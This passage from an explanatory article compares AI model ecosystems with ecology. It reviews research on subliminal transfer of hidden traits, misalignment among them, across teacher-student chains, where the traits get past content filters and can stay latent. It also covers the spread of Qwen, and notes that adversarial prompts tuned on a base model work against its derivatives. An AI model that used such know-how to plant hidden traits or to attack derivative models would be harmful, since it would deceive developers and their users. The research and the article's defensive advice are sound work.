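| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Internal shift, relative to the chain's teacher |
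|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | About 58% |

The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. After the large initial drop, the share of answers mentioning owls fell by an average of about 10 percent of its value per generation, and the decline slowed. Two curves fit these results about equally well, one falling to zero and the other leveling off at 23 percent. By generation 30 they would give about 3 and 23 percent, so a longer chain could show which is right.

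Vo and colleagues chose the teachers for two of the three chains because a large share of those teachers' number answers passed the filter, which gave the students plenty of data. The rates in the table therefore describe favourable conditions for the trait. Among eight teachers trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, the share that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, although all eight named the owl every time. With another teacher, only 444 answers passed and the preference did not noticeably transfer. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its first student's owl mentions fell from 36.7 to 3.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the original model on the same questions.

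A student could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. This is weak evidence on its own, because the failed chain also produced a positive reading when the system prompt was in place. The researchers got stronger evidence by taking the internal difference between each tenth-generation student and the original model and adding it to the original model's activity. With no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 19 percent of its answers. Differences taken from students in the failed chain and in a control chain had no effect.

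### When traits grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether training on a predecessor's outputs makes a trait stronger. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and had a language model score each trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

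When each new model started from the original weights and imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough data, one trait lasted 20 cycles without growing. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26. The growth did not recur in any of ten repetitions with the same first model and new random seeds. When models wrote free-standing documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. Growth usually also made the text less coherent, as with the "luckiest" model, which ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

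Traits grew reliably once the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Each new model also started from its predecessor's weights. Traits often grew stronger from cycle to cycle, and the text stayed fairly coherent, though sentences became shorter. When the researchers restarted each cycle from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

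The main difference between the two designs is that Roe and colleagues trained on advice and documents that openly displayed the trait, without filtering it out. Vo and colleagues allowed only numbers through, so their chains measured transmission through data that didn't openly show the trait. Both studies restarted from the original weights in their imitation experiments, and in both the traits usually decayed or persisted. Traits grew under a procedure that both added a preference and carried the weights forward, so the two changes were not tested separately. The preference is a form of selection, since every pair rewarded the newer model's answer over the original's.

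### Fading, persisting and spreading

A simple calculation shows how much restarting matters. Let x be the strength of a trait, with x = 0 in the base model. A student that starts from the base model and imitates its teacher recovers a fraction c of the trait:

x_new = c·x

In Vo and colleagues' chains, each generation after the first retained an average of about 90% of a trait, a rate at which half of the trait would be gone after about seven generations. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, which used larger datasets, the fraction retained was close to 100%. If a model continues training from its current weights on exact samples of its own output, the average update is zero, so the trait changes only through random drift.

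If an added preference pushes the model away from the original by k times the trait's current strength, x, the new strength is (1 + k)x when the weights carry over between cycles and kx when each cycle restarts from the original. With k = 0.5, five cycles multiply the trait's strength by 7.6 if the weights carry over and by 0.03 if they do not. This greatly simplifies preference training, but it matches the pattern that Roe and colleagues found.

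A trait can spread to more models even as it weakens with each generation. If each carrier taught three students and c were 0.9, the fifth generation would contain 243 carriers, each with 59 percent of the original strength. The share of models with the trait would grow only if carriers taught more students than other models did. Without selection, that could happen by luck, or because a teacher was popular for reasons unrelated to the trait.

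In all these experiments, each student learned from a single teacher. Real models learn from many sources, and Vo and colleagues consider it an open question whether a hidden trait survives such mixing. Text from other model families would probably dilute the trait, since traits transfer best between models with the same base. The danger is therefore greatest when a company trains new models on the output of its own earlier ones.

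### What filtering can and cannot do

Filtering by content works against traits that the text displays, such as the superstitious advice in Roe and colleagues' experiments. It works much less well between models that share a base. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may be insufficient even in principle, because the signal lies in the text's statistical patterns rather than in its meaning. The paraphrase study supports this, since its sentences kept their meaning and still carried the preference. Between models from different families, meaning probably carries more of the trait, so a careful content filter can catch more of it.

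Filters can still help by accident. Vo and colleagues' numbers-only filter stopped one teacher's influence by discarding nearly all its data, but the filter would fail if the developer generated more. Comparing a teacher's output with the original model's might catch some signals a reader would miss, such as the altered number frequencies in Pythia. The post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that no method can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer, and that an existing countermeasure requires the developer to know the trait in advance.

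Examining the teacher is often easier than examining its data. A teacher that names owls in every answer is easy to catch, even if the numbers it generates look normal. But a tenth-generation student in Vo and colleagues' chains would pass the same test if the tester left out the system prompt. Developers should therefore test teachers under several system prompts, including the one used in training, and record which model wrote each dataset and which base model that model came from. With those records, they could choose a teacher from a different family or restart from a base model that predates the trait.

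## A new model family enters an established population

Traits pass most easily between models that share a base model, so their spread depends partly on which base models developers choose. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, that choice has changed quickly. In August 2024, 44 percent of new derivatives were built on Meta's Llama. By February 2026, Llama's share had fallen to 11 percent, and 69 percent were built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ecologists call it an invasion when a newcomer starts out rare, establishes itself and grows in number. The term doesn't imply harm or intent. Invasion theory predicts when a newcomer can establish itself, how much it changes the community and when the order of arrival matters.

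### Growth when rare

A newcomer can invade if its population grows while it is still too rare to affect anyone. The usual way to work this out is with the Lotka–Volterra competition model, which Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, used for simulations. For one resident and one newcomer, with each abundance measured relative to what the species would reach alone, the model is

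newcomer's growth per head = 1 − N − aR

resident's growth per head = 1 − R − bN

where N is the newcomer's abundance, R is the resident's, a is how strongly the resident inhibits the newcomer, and b is how strongly the newcomer inhibits the resident. Before the newcomer arrives, R is 1. The newcomer starts with N close to 0, so its growth per head is 1 − a, and it spreads if a is below 1. In other words, the resident must hold the newcomer back less than it holds itself back.

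With a = 0.6, the newcomer grows at a rate of 0.4 and becomes ten times as common in about six units of time. What happens next depends on b.

| a | b | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Both persist, the newcomer at 0.77 and the resident at 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | The newcomer replaces the resident |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | The newcomer fails |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | A rare newcomer fails, whichever species it is |

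The last row is an example of a priority effect, in which the order of arrival determines which species persist. Here, either species can keep the other out if it arrives first, but the newcomer can still win if it arrives with more than two-thirds of the resident's abundance.

Now suppose there are S residents, and all of them inhibit one another and the newcomer with the same strength a. If a is below 1, the newcomer's growth rate when rare is

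(1 − a)/(1 + (S − 1)a)

With a competition strength of a = 0.5, the newcomer's growth rate is 0.50 against one resident, 0.17 against five and 0.09 against ten. With five residents and a = 0.8, it is 0.05. Real competition strengths vary, so some newcomers have negative growth rates, more often when the average is close to zero. Under this model, invasions should therefore become rarer as residents become more numerous or compete more strongly.

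### Invasions of 17 bacterial communities

Hu, Barbier, Bunin and Gore tested these predictions with 80 kinds of bacteria from soil, tree leaves and the Charles River in Massachusetts. They put together 17 communities, each from a different set of 20 species. Every day they diluted the communities 30-fold in fresh nutrients and added a few cells of the original species to imitate migration. On day six they introduced a species from outside the set. They counted the invasion as a success if the newcomer made up more than 0.08 percent of the community on day twelve.

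Before the invasions, eight communities were fluctuating persistently and nine were stable. Newcomers succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts to invade the fluctuating communities and in 1 of 60 attempts to invade the stable ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the eightfold estimate is imprecise because the stable group had only one success. Hu and colleagues suggest that fluctuations create temporary openings for newcomers.

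All 17 communities grew in a medium with extra glucose and urea, which makes these bacteria compete more strongly, for instance by changing the acidity. About 7 percent of newcomers succeeded in this medium, compared with 56 percent in a medium without the supplements. Successful invasions changed the set of surviving species more under strong competition, by 53 percent relative to an uninvaded control, compared with 39 percent under weak competition. Only 11 invasions succeeded under strong competition, and the true difference could be as small as 2 percentage points. The change was not always harmful, since successful newcomers usually raised the total mass of bacteria.

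How fast a species grew alone did not predict whether it could invade. The fastest-growing newcomer, a *Bacillus*, succeeded in 2 of 37 attempts, while a *Pseudomonas* with typical growth succeeded in 16 of 35.

### Why diversity alone is a poor guide

Charles Elton thought simple communities, such as those on oceanic islands and in crop fields, were easier to invade. A later argument was that a diverse community leaves fewer resources unused. The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the invasion paradox* (Zhu and Momeni, 2024) cites an experiment in which *E. coli* survived less well in soil with more diverse microbes, but also riverbank surveys that found more foreign plant species in places with more native ones.

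Hu and colleagues' results help explain the disagreement, because they show that more diverse communities can be easier or harder to invade, depending on what caused the difference in diversity. In the 17 communities, newcomers succeeded in 13 percent of attempts when six to nine resident species had survived and in 3 percent when two to five had. This was because fluctuating communities kept about twice as many species and were also easier to invade. In the medium with weak competition, however, starting with 20 species instead of 12 lowered the success rate from 85 to 56 percent.

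The fraction of the original species that survived while the community was forming was a better predictor of invasion success (correlation 0.77). This makes sense because the newcomers came from the same collection as the residents. If 40 percent of the original species survived, a newcomer should have roughly a 40 percent chance, unless arriving late is a disadvantage (a priority effect). It apparently was under strong competition, where between 10 and 45 percent of the original species survived in the 17 communities, but only 7 percent of newcomers did.

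Zhu and Momeni simulated communities of microbes that affect one another through chemicals. As the number of resident species rose, newcomers became less likely to join without driving out a resident and more likely to displace one. Because these trends oppose each other, resistance to invasion was often highest at an intermediate number of species. Communities that lost species after a small disturbance resisted newcomers less than 2 percent of the time, so the kind of stability that May's criterion describes probably matters for invasion too.

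### Family trees of open models

The family trees on Hugging Face are the closest thing to a record of invasions among AI models. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed them for 1.86 million models, using the parent that each developer had named. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tuned models and the rest were quantizations, which are compressed copies that store the weights less precisely. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants, but the tree reached five generations. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Successful invaders grow along a similar curve in the Lotka–Volterra model, but most new products also spread this way.

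Models from the same family had more similar labels than models chosen at random. Models separated by more generations were less alike. Siblings closely resembled each other, and so did cousins.

Licences changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child pairs. Most changes were from licences that restrict use, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0. Some of these changes may have broken the parent's terms. Parents often listed many languages, while their children usually listed one or a few, most often English. A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's on average. In about 30 percent of derivatives, the documentation's wording indicated that software had written it.

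These are only labels, so a derivative that lists only English may still write Chinese as well as its parent does. Similarly, a recorded licence change may not reflect a choice by the developer if a popular tool fills in a default licence.

### From Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 prominent open language models. It counted only derivatives that named one of these models as their parent and had more than five downloads, and it left out copies that people had merely converted to run on their own computers. The table shows three families' shares of each month's new derivatives.

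| Family | Earlier share | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | 57% in December 2023 | At most 4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 44% in August 2024 | 11% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1% in January 2024 | 69% |

The Mistral figure for 2026 is the share of all European models. Spam made up most of the June 2024 jump that first appeared to put Qwen in the lead. Qwen's lasting rise began with the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and its share was at least 40 percent from May 2025 onwards.

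Downloads followed later, and by September 2025 Qwen had 325.4 million in total and Llama had 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. Chinese developers received 44 percent of downloads of popular new models, compared with 28 percent for American developers, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which reports figures from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

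The gap kept widening in 2026. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the year to August, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026). On the same platform, Google had 418 million and Meta 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba's own figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion in six months, is not comparable with these.

Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, according to Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes. That was 2.6 times the total for all Meta models and 4.7 times the total for Llama alone. Google's models had 82,506. Developers were adding roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That is about what the daily rate would produce. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, possibly because it counts models on other platforms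 or uses looser rules.

Neither derivatives nor downloads measure use directly. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Most models on Hugging Face are hardly used. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻) reports that 1.5 percent of the platform's models accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Naming a derivative's parent is also optional, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that nobody checks the name. Qwen's lead is too large for such errors to explain, but its exact share is uncertain.

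Llama remained popular after it lost its lead. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described 2025 as the end of Llama, but people downloaded Llama models another 152 million times between September 2025 and March 2026. In May 2026, a Llama model still had the most lifetime downloads among models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and another had the most among those with 50 to 100 billion.

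Qwen is the most common parent, but it is not the most-used open model everywhere. Lambert and Brand had data on each month's ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Meta's share of the text these models processed fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. In January 2026 the leaders were DeepSeek, with 31.1 percent, and Xiaomi, with 27.2 percent.

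### Which predictions fit

Qwen clearly grew when rare. In January 2024 there was about one new Qwen derivative for every 99 others, and in February 2026 there were about 69 for every 31 others. The ratio rose 220-fold in 25 months, or by an average of 24 percent a month. Growth was uneven, and the figures cover many successive Qwen releases rather than one newcomer spreading unaided.

The Lotka–Volterra model also assumes a fixed limit on total numbers, whereas downloads of the tracked models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. Llama could therefore lose share while its downloads rose. Competition is more direct when developers choose a base model, because a fine-tuned model normally has one parent, so one family can gain share of new derivatives only at the others' expense. Competition for downloads is weaker because a developer can download several models without giving any up, which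 may be why newcomers establish themselves fairly easily. IBM's Granite models had 8.6 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, about 0.4 percent of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand had tracked. That share is small, but it exceeds the 0.08 percent threshold that Hu and colleagues set for bacteria.

An invader may succeed by filling a vacant niche, one that the residents leave unused. Qwen came in many sizes and for many tasks, with frequent updates, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Small models were especially important, since those with fewer than 10 billion weights received about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Qwen had 44 percent of the downloads in that group. Permissive licences may also have helped. More than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive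 licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, and the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found suggest that developers want them.

The niche was probably not vacant, though. Meta also offered small models, and Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's earlier success to its range of sizes and what they call a permissive licence. The explanation also risks being circular, because one can find an unfilled need for almost any product after it succeeds. A fair test would define vacant niches in advance, then check whether models released into them gained more derivatives than equally capable models released elsewhere.

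Open models have had three leading parents in little more than two years, which looks more like Hu and colleagues' fluctuating communities than their stable ones. New releases also came in bursts. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes a marked increase in Chinese open releases between February and July 2025. Meta released Llama 4 that April, and adoption of its models then levelled off. But Qwen's lasting rise had begun the previous September, so a disappointing Llama 4 could have sped up the change but not started it. The bacterial fluctuations arose from the species' effects on one another, whereas model releases are decisions made by companies. There is only one history to observe, so nobody can tell whether Qwen would have taken over in a calmer market.

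The number of introductions is another possible cause. A species is more likely to establish itself if it arrives often or in large numbers. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, and each release gave developers another chance to switch to Qwen. A company that releases few models might fail even if each one is good.

**Advantage of the incumbent.** Any priority effect in 2024 was too weak for Llama's early lead to keep Qwen out. Llama did keep some advantage, since it still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives despite few new releases. Qwen may now have a stronger position than Llama had. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Hugging Face describing Qwen as "embedded in the default workflow" of developers. Tools, tutorials and published settings accumulate around a popular base model, which makes it easier to keep using.

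This could produce what ecologists call an Allee effect, in which a population grows poorly when it is small and better once it is common. Two of the bacterial species in Hu and colleagues' experiment had strong Allee effects but still invaded occasionally. A company can get a new model past the stage when it is rare by launching it with heavy publicity and ready-made tools, much as the late arrival in the two-species example could win by arriving in large numbers.

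OpenAI's open models show that a newcomer can still attract users. By May 2026, its gpt-oss-20b had more downloads than any Qwen model with 10 to 50 billion parameters. Six months after release, the larger gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. Qwen's share of new derivative models still rose, so incumbents may have a greater advantage among developers who adapt models than among people who only download them.

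Proving a priority effect would require several similar markets in which the same model families arrived in different orders. Size classes or languages could serve as rough substitutes, provided that developers in one did not copy choices made in another. Nobody has measured the interaction strengths, so the prediction that stronger competition makes invasions rarer but more disruptive is untested for AI models. Estimating a and b from monthly shares would be difficult because a better release, a price cut or a new tool can change several families' shares at once. Inferring causes from the family trees is difficult for the same reason, and the newsletter writer manlius cautions that patterns in a similar map of Hugging Face do not identify their causes.

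### What a new leading parent passes on

Some of what a fine-tuned model inherits from its parent can be measured. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees from three base models by repeatedly fine-tuning models on different tasks. Training on a task raises the probability that a model assigns to that task's examples, and a child keeps much of the increase even after training on something else. Using only these probabilities, measured on the original training examples, the researchers identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing in the seven-model trees. The trees were complete and the researchers knew all the tasks involved, which is seldom true of models on Hugging Face.

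Weaknesses can also persist through fine-tuning. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and others on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a pretrained model worked better against its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts optimised on unrelated models. Studying one popular base model may therefore help an attacker exploit thousands of models derived from it.

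Such a fault could reach many products that do not carry a Chinese company's name. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many were compressed or converted to run on particular hardware. These changes are usually meant to preserve the original model's behaviour, so they should preserve most of its faults too.

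In August 2024, the chance that two randomly chosen derivatives both had a Llama parent was about 19 percent (0.44²). By February 2026, the chance that both had a Qwen parent was about 48 percent (0.69²). This increases the opportunities for subliminal learning, but Qwen models of different sizes start from different weights, so the proportion of pairs with a shared starting point must be well below 48 percent.

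A family tree also leaves out traits that a model picks up from training text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, started from Qwen's weights but learned from text written by DeepSeek's R1. Its documented ancestry does not show which habits came from which company. Training can also make models with the same ancestor less alike, as manlius notes, and unrelated models more alike.

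Counting a base model's derivatives cannot show whether they inherit its political slant, factual errors or tendency to flatter users. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on identical data, then measure how much of the original difference between them remained. Repeating the experiment with small and large datasets would show how much training it takes to remove an inherited trait.

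## When a data source or a teacher model declines

Developers can keep building on a popular base model because anyone can keep a copy of its weights. Other sources are less secure. People may stop writing the public text that models learn from, and a company may stop rivals from training on its model's answers. Ecologists study how similar losses spread through food chains, and they distinguish effects that pass down from a consumer to its food from those that pass up from the food to its consumer.

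### Otters, urchins and kelp

Sea otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, a seaweed that forms underwater forests. In the 1990s the otter population of western Alaska began to decline by about 25 percent a year, which removes nine-tenths of a population in eight years. James Estes and colleagues reported in Science in 1998 that around Adak Island the mass of urchins had grown eightfold and the density of kelp had fallen to a twelfth of its earlier level. They blamed killer whales, which had started hunting otters. Otter numbers held steady in a lagoon that the whales could not easily enter, but fell by about three-quarters in a nearby bay.

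This is a trophic cascade, which Ripple, Estes and colleagues (2016), in *What is a Trophic Cascade?*, define as an indirect effect that starts with a predator and spreads down through a food web. Urchins overgrazing kelp would not count on its own, because they reduce their food directly. Fish losing their shelter when the kelp goes would not count either, because that effect spreads up the food web. Predators can also start a cascade by frightening their prey. Where tiger sharks are present, dugongs and sea turtles feed less and the seagrass grows better.

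### Wolves in Yellowstone

The most famous trophic cascade on land, in Yellowstone National Park, also shows the danger of relying on weak evidence. By the 1920s people had wiped out the park's wolves, and elk then browsed the willows and aspens so heavily that few grew tall. Wolves returned in 1995 and 1996. In *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025) estimated that the average willow's crown volume increased by about 1,500 percent between 2001 and 2020, from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres. They calculated that this effect was stronger than 82 percent of those in a worldwide review.

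The willows' average height had only about doubled, from 92 to 192 centimetres. Nobody had measured their volume. The researchers calculated it from height with the formula

ln(volume) = 3.2511 × ln(height) − 1.1763

which makes volume grow as height to the power 3.25. A willow that doubles in height therefore becomes 9.5 times as large on paper. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, call the formula circular, because the volumes behind it were themselves calculated from height and two measurements of width. That is slightly harsh, since the widths do record how willows broaden as they grow. But the formula adds no new information about the willows in the study, and elk had browsed many of those out of the rounded shape it assumes.

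Their other objections are harder to answer. Only three of the 22 plots that researchers measured in 2020 had measurements from 2001, so the comparison is largely between different plots. Hunters outside the park also killed elk that migrated across its boundary, which would have helped the willows with or without wolves. David Cooper, one of the critics, had collected the height data with Tom Hobbs. Their 20-year experiment, which varied both browsing and the water supply, pointed to a fairly weak cascade.

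A similar dispute concerns aspens. Luke Painter and colleagues reported a 152-fold increase in saplings, from none in 1997–98 to 1,460 per hectare in 2020–21. Because a ratio cannot start from zero, they added half a sapling to each plot. A plot covered 0.006 hectares, so half a sapling amounts to 83 per hectare, but they used 9.6. *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone* (MacNulty, Brice and colleagues, 2025) corrected the increase to 17.5-fold. Even this figure depends on an arbitrary choice, because adding a tenth of a sapling instead of half would make it 88-fold. More than half the plots still had no saplings.

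The critics accept that a cascade occurred but dispute how strong it was and how much of it wolves caused. *Linking individual bioenergetics to ecosystem dynamics with integral projection models* (2026), which MacNulty also co-wrote, fitted a simulated food web to counts of Yellowstone's elk, bison, wolves and cougars and reproduced the predators' indirect effect on woody plants. In the simulation, the return of predators also helped the bison, although wolves and cougars prey on them. So the effects of adding or removing one species can be hard to guess even when every link is known.

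### Fewer questions and fewer visits

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions, has been an important source of training text for language models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, programmers could ask the same questions of a model trained partly on the site. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with that on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

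This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Posting had been declining for years, and technology companies were laying off staff, but a general slump in online forums should have affected the comparison sites too. Posting fell most in the most widely used programming languages, for which models have the most training text. If people had stopped posting only trivial questions, the remaining posts should have received better ratings, but the study found no significant change. The comparison sites could still differ from Stack Overflow in other ways. For example, a downturn in American technology firms might not affect Russian programmers.

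A fall in public posts also doesn't prove that people reason less about programming. The same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, as *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out. This is a different kind of loss for model developers, because a company that runs a chatbot may be able to train on its users' questions and their reports of whether the code worked, but its rivals cannot. The answers in those chats also come from a model, whereas those on Stack Overflow came mostly from people.

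The evidence on Wikipedia is less consistent. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that, among new and popular articles, views and edits declined more for those whose content resembled what ChatGPT could write than for those whose content did not. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) compare this to the pattern on Stack Overflow in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. An earlier study by Neal Reeves and colleagues found no overall drop in Wikipedia activity after ChatGPT's release, although visits grew less in languages whose speakers had access to it.

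In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that Wikipedia's page views from humans had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It blamed AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for social video. The foundation had just improved its detection of bots that imitate human visitors. If the previous year's figures still included some of those bots, part of the fall comes from the change in counting.

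News publishers depend on search engines for many of their readers. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat data published by the Reuters Institute. But the comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, and Google often changes how it ranks pages. Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of searches that showed an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one. Some of this difference may arise because Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which a short answer may settle.

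These declines are the closest match in AI to a trophic cascade, because the consumer reduces the production of its own resource. The match is loose, since a model doesn't use up a post by reading it, and the harm comes from a change in people's behaviour, as it does with the frightened dugongs. By the strict definition, the fall in posts is a direct effect of the consumer on its food, and any harm to later models is a bottom-up effect, like the harm to fish that lose their kelp.

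Site owners can also respond to the models by asking crawlers to stay away, much as plants have defences that limit how much herbivores eat. *Consent in Crisis* (Data Provenance Initiative, 2024) found that within a year such requests had closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and 28 percent of the text from its best-maintained sources. These requests reduce the supply of text for developers who comply, even if people write as much as before.

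### What a quarter fewer posts does to the mix

Suppose people write 70 of every 100 new posts that a developer collects and models write the other 30. If the human posts fall by a quarter and the synthetic ones stay at 30, the total is 52.5 + 30 = 82.5, and the human share is

52.5/82.5 = 64 percent

The share falls by only six percentage points, so a developer who watches the percentage may miss how much human writing has gone.

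| Change | Human posts | Synthetic posts | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Human posts fall by a quarter | 52.5 | 30 | 64% |
| Human posts fall by half | 35 | 30 | 54% |
| Human posts fall by a quarter, synthetic posts rise by half | 52.5 | 45 | 54% |

In the simple model built on May's equations, the exaggeration needed for a shared fault to grow falls from 3.3-fold to 2.75-fold when human posts drop by a quarter. A lineage can avoid model collapse with much less than 64 percent real data, so this drop alone is unlikely to cause it.

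The missing posts matter more for new subjects. An old archive of Stack Overflow still covers software from 2015, but it has no questions about a library released last month. Programmers used to discover such a library's undocumented faults together, in public. Models can partly make up for this loss by reading the documentation and running code to see what happens, but similar checks are harder for a local tax rule or a rare disease.

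Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much the fall in posting has weakened later models. Researchers could test models on software libraries that are equally complex and well documented but have different numbers of public questions. They could then train a small model without some of those questions and measure how much worse its answers are.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar ask how far such a decline could go. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, and knowledge of a particular situation, such as one investor's plans and tolerance for risk. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful. People who make an effort to learn gain both and, as a side effect, add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. Nobody rewards them for this contribution, so people make less effort than would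 be best for society, even without AI.

Now an AI agent starts giving accurate advice about each person's situation. People learn less because they already have a good answer, and each of them is better off for the moment. But they also contribute less to the shared stock of general knowledge, and as it shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, so people learn even less. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, the stock eventually falls to zero. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this knowledge collapse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) uses the term differently, for a narrowing of what people learn when they rely on chatbots.

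Kallel and El Louadi reduce the feedback to one line:

next stock = (1 − δ) × G + λ × effort

Here G is the present stock of general knowledge, δ is the fraction that goes out of date in each period, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. We can see the tipping point by setting δ and λ to 0.1 and supposing that effort equals (1 − a) × G²/(G² + 0.09), where a is the accuracy of the AI's advice. This rule is invented for illustration, but it has the two features that matter: people make less effort when the advice is better and more when there is more general knowledge to build on.

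| Accuracy of advice (a) | Stock settles at | Stock collapses if it starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | Any level |

More accurate advice lowers the stock gradually at first and makes it easier to push into collapse. Above an accuracy of 0.4, the upper resting point disappears and the stock collapses from any starting level. The full model has the same pattern.

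A collapse of this kind would be slow. If the advice suddenly improved from nothing to an accuracy of 0.5, the stock in this example would still be at 0.59 after ten periods. Withdrawing the advice then would let the stock recover to 0.90, but once the stock fell below 0.10, withdrawing the advice would no longer help. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that quick action may still rescue coral reefs after they have passed a tipping point. In Yellowstone, action may have come too late. According to the Ecological Society of America's *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems*, Hobbs and Cooper concluded that nearly a century without predators had turned streamside willow stands into grassland, which resisted change after the predators returned.

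The result depends most on how strongly people cut their effort when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi note that nobody has estimated this. Professional standards or curiosity could keep people learning. People could also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find. If most of them did, the central mechanism would fail. The decline on Stack Overflow shows that people withdrew from one public source, but not what they did with the time.

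Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is becoming harder to defend in mathematics and programming, where AI models can check their own results. However, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar examined a version of their model in which AI generates useful synthetic data. A collapse was still possible unless such data could fully replace human effort, but it left some general knowledge instead of none, so its severity would depend on how much remained.

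Their proposed remedies differ greatly in practicality. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model, and few would object to them. Another remedy is to make AI advice deliberately less precise, which they show can prevent collapse. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary of the research, describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient whose doctor received deliberately imprecise advice, because nobody has measured the effect it is meant to prevent.

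*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a related model in which people can do a task themselves, use AI or not do it at all. The more they use AI, the more of its output enters later training data and the worse later AI models become. The effect on welfare depends on how severe this decline is and on how strong people's incentive was to do the task without AI. If people still had the skills, they would presumably return to doing the task themselves as AI got worse, which would slow the decline.

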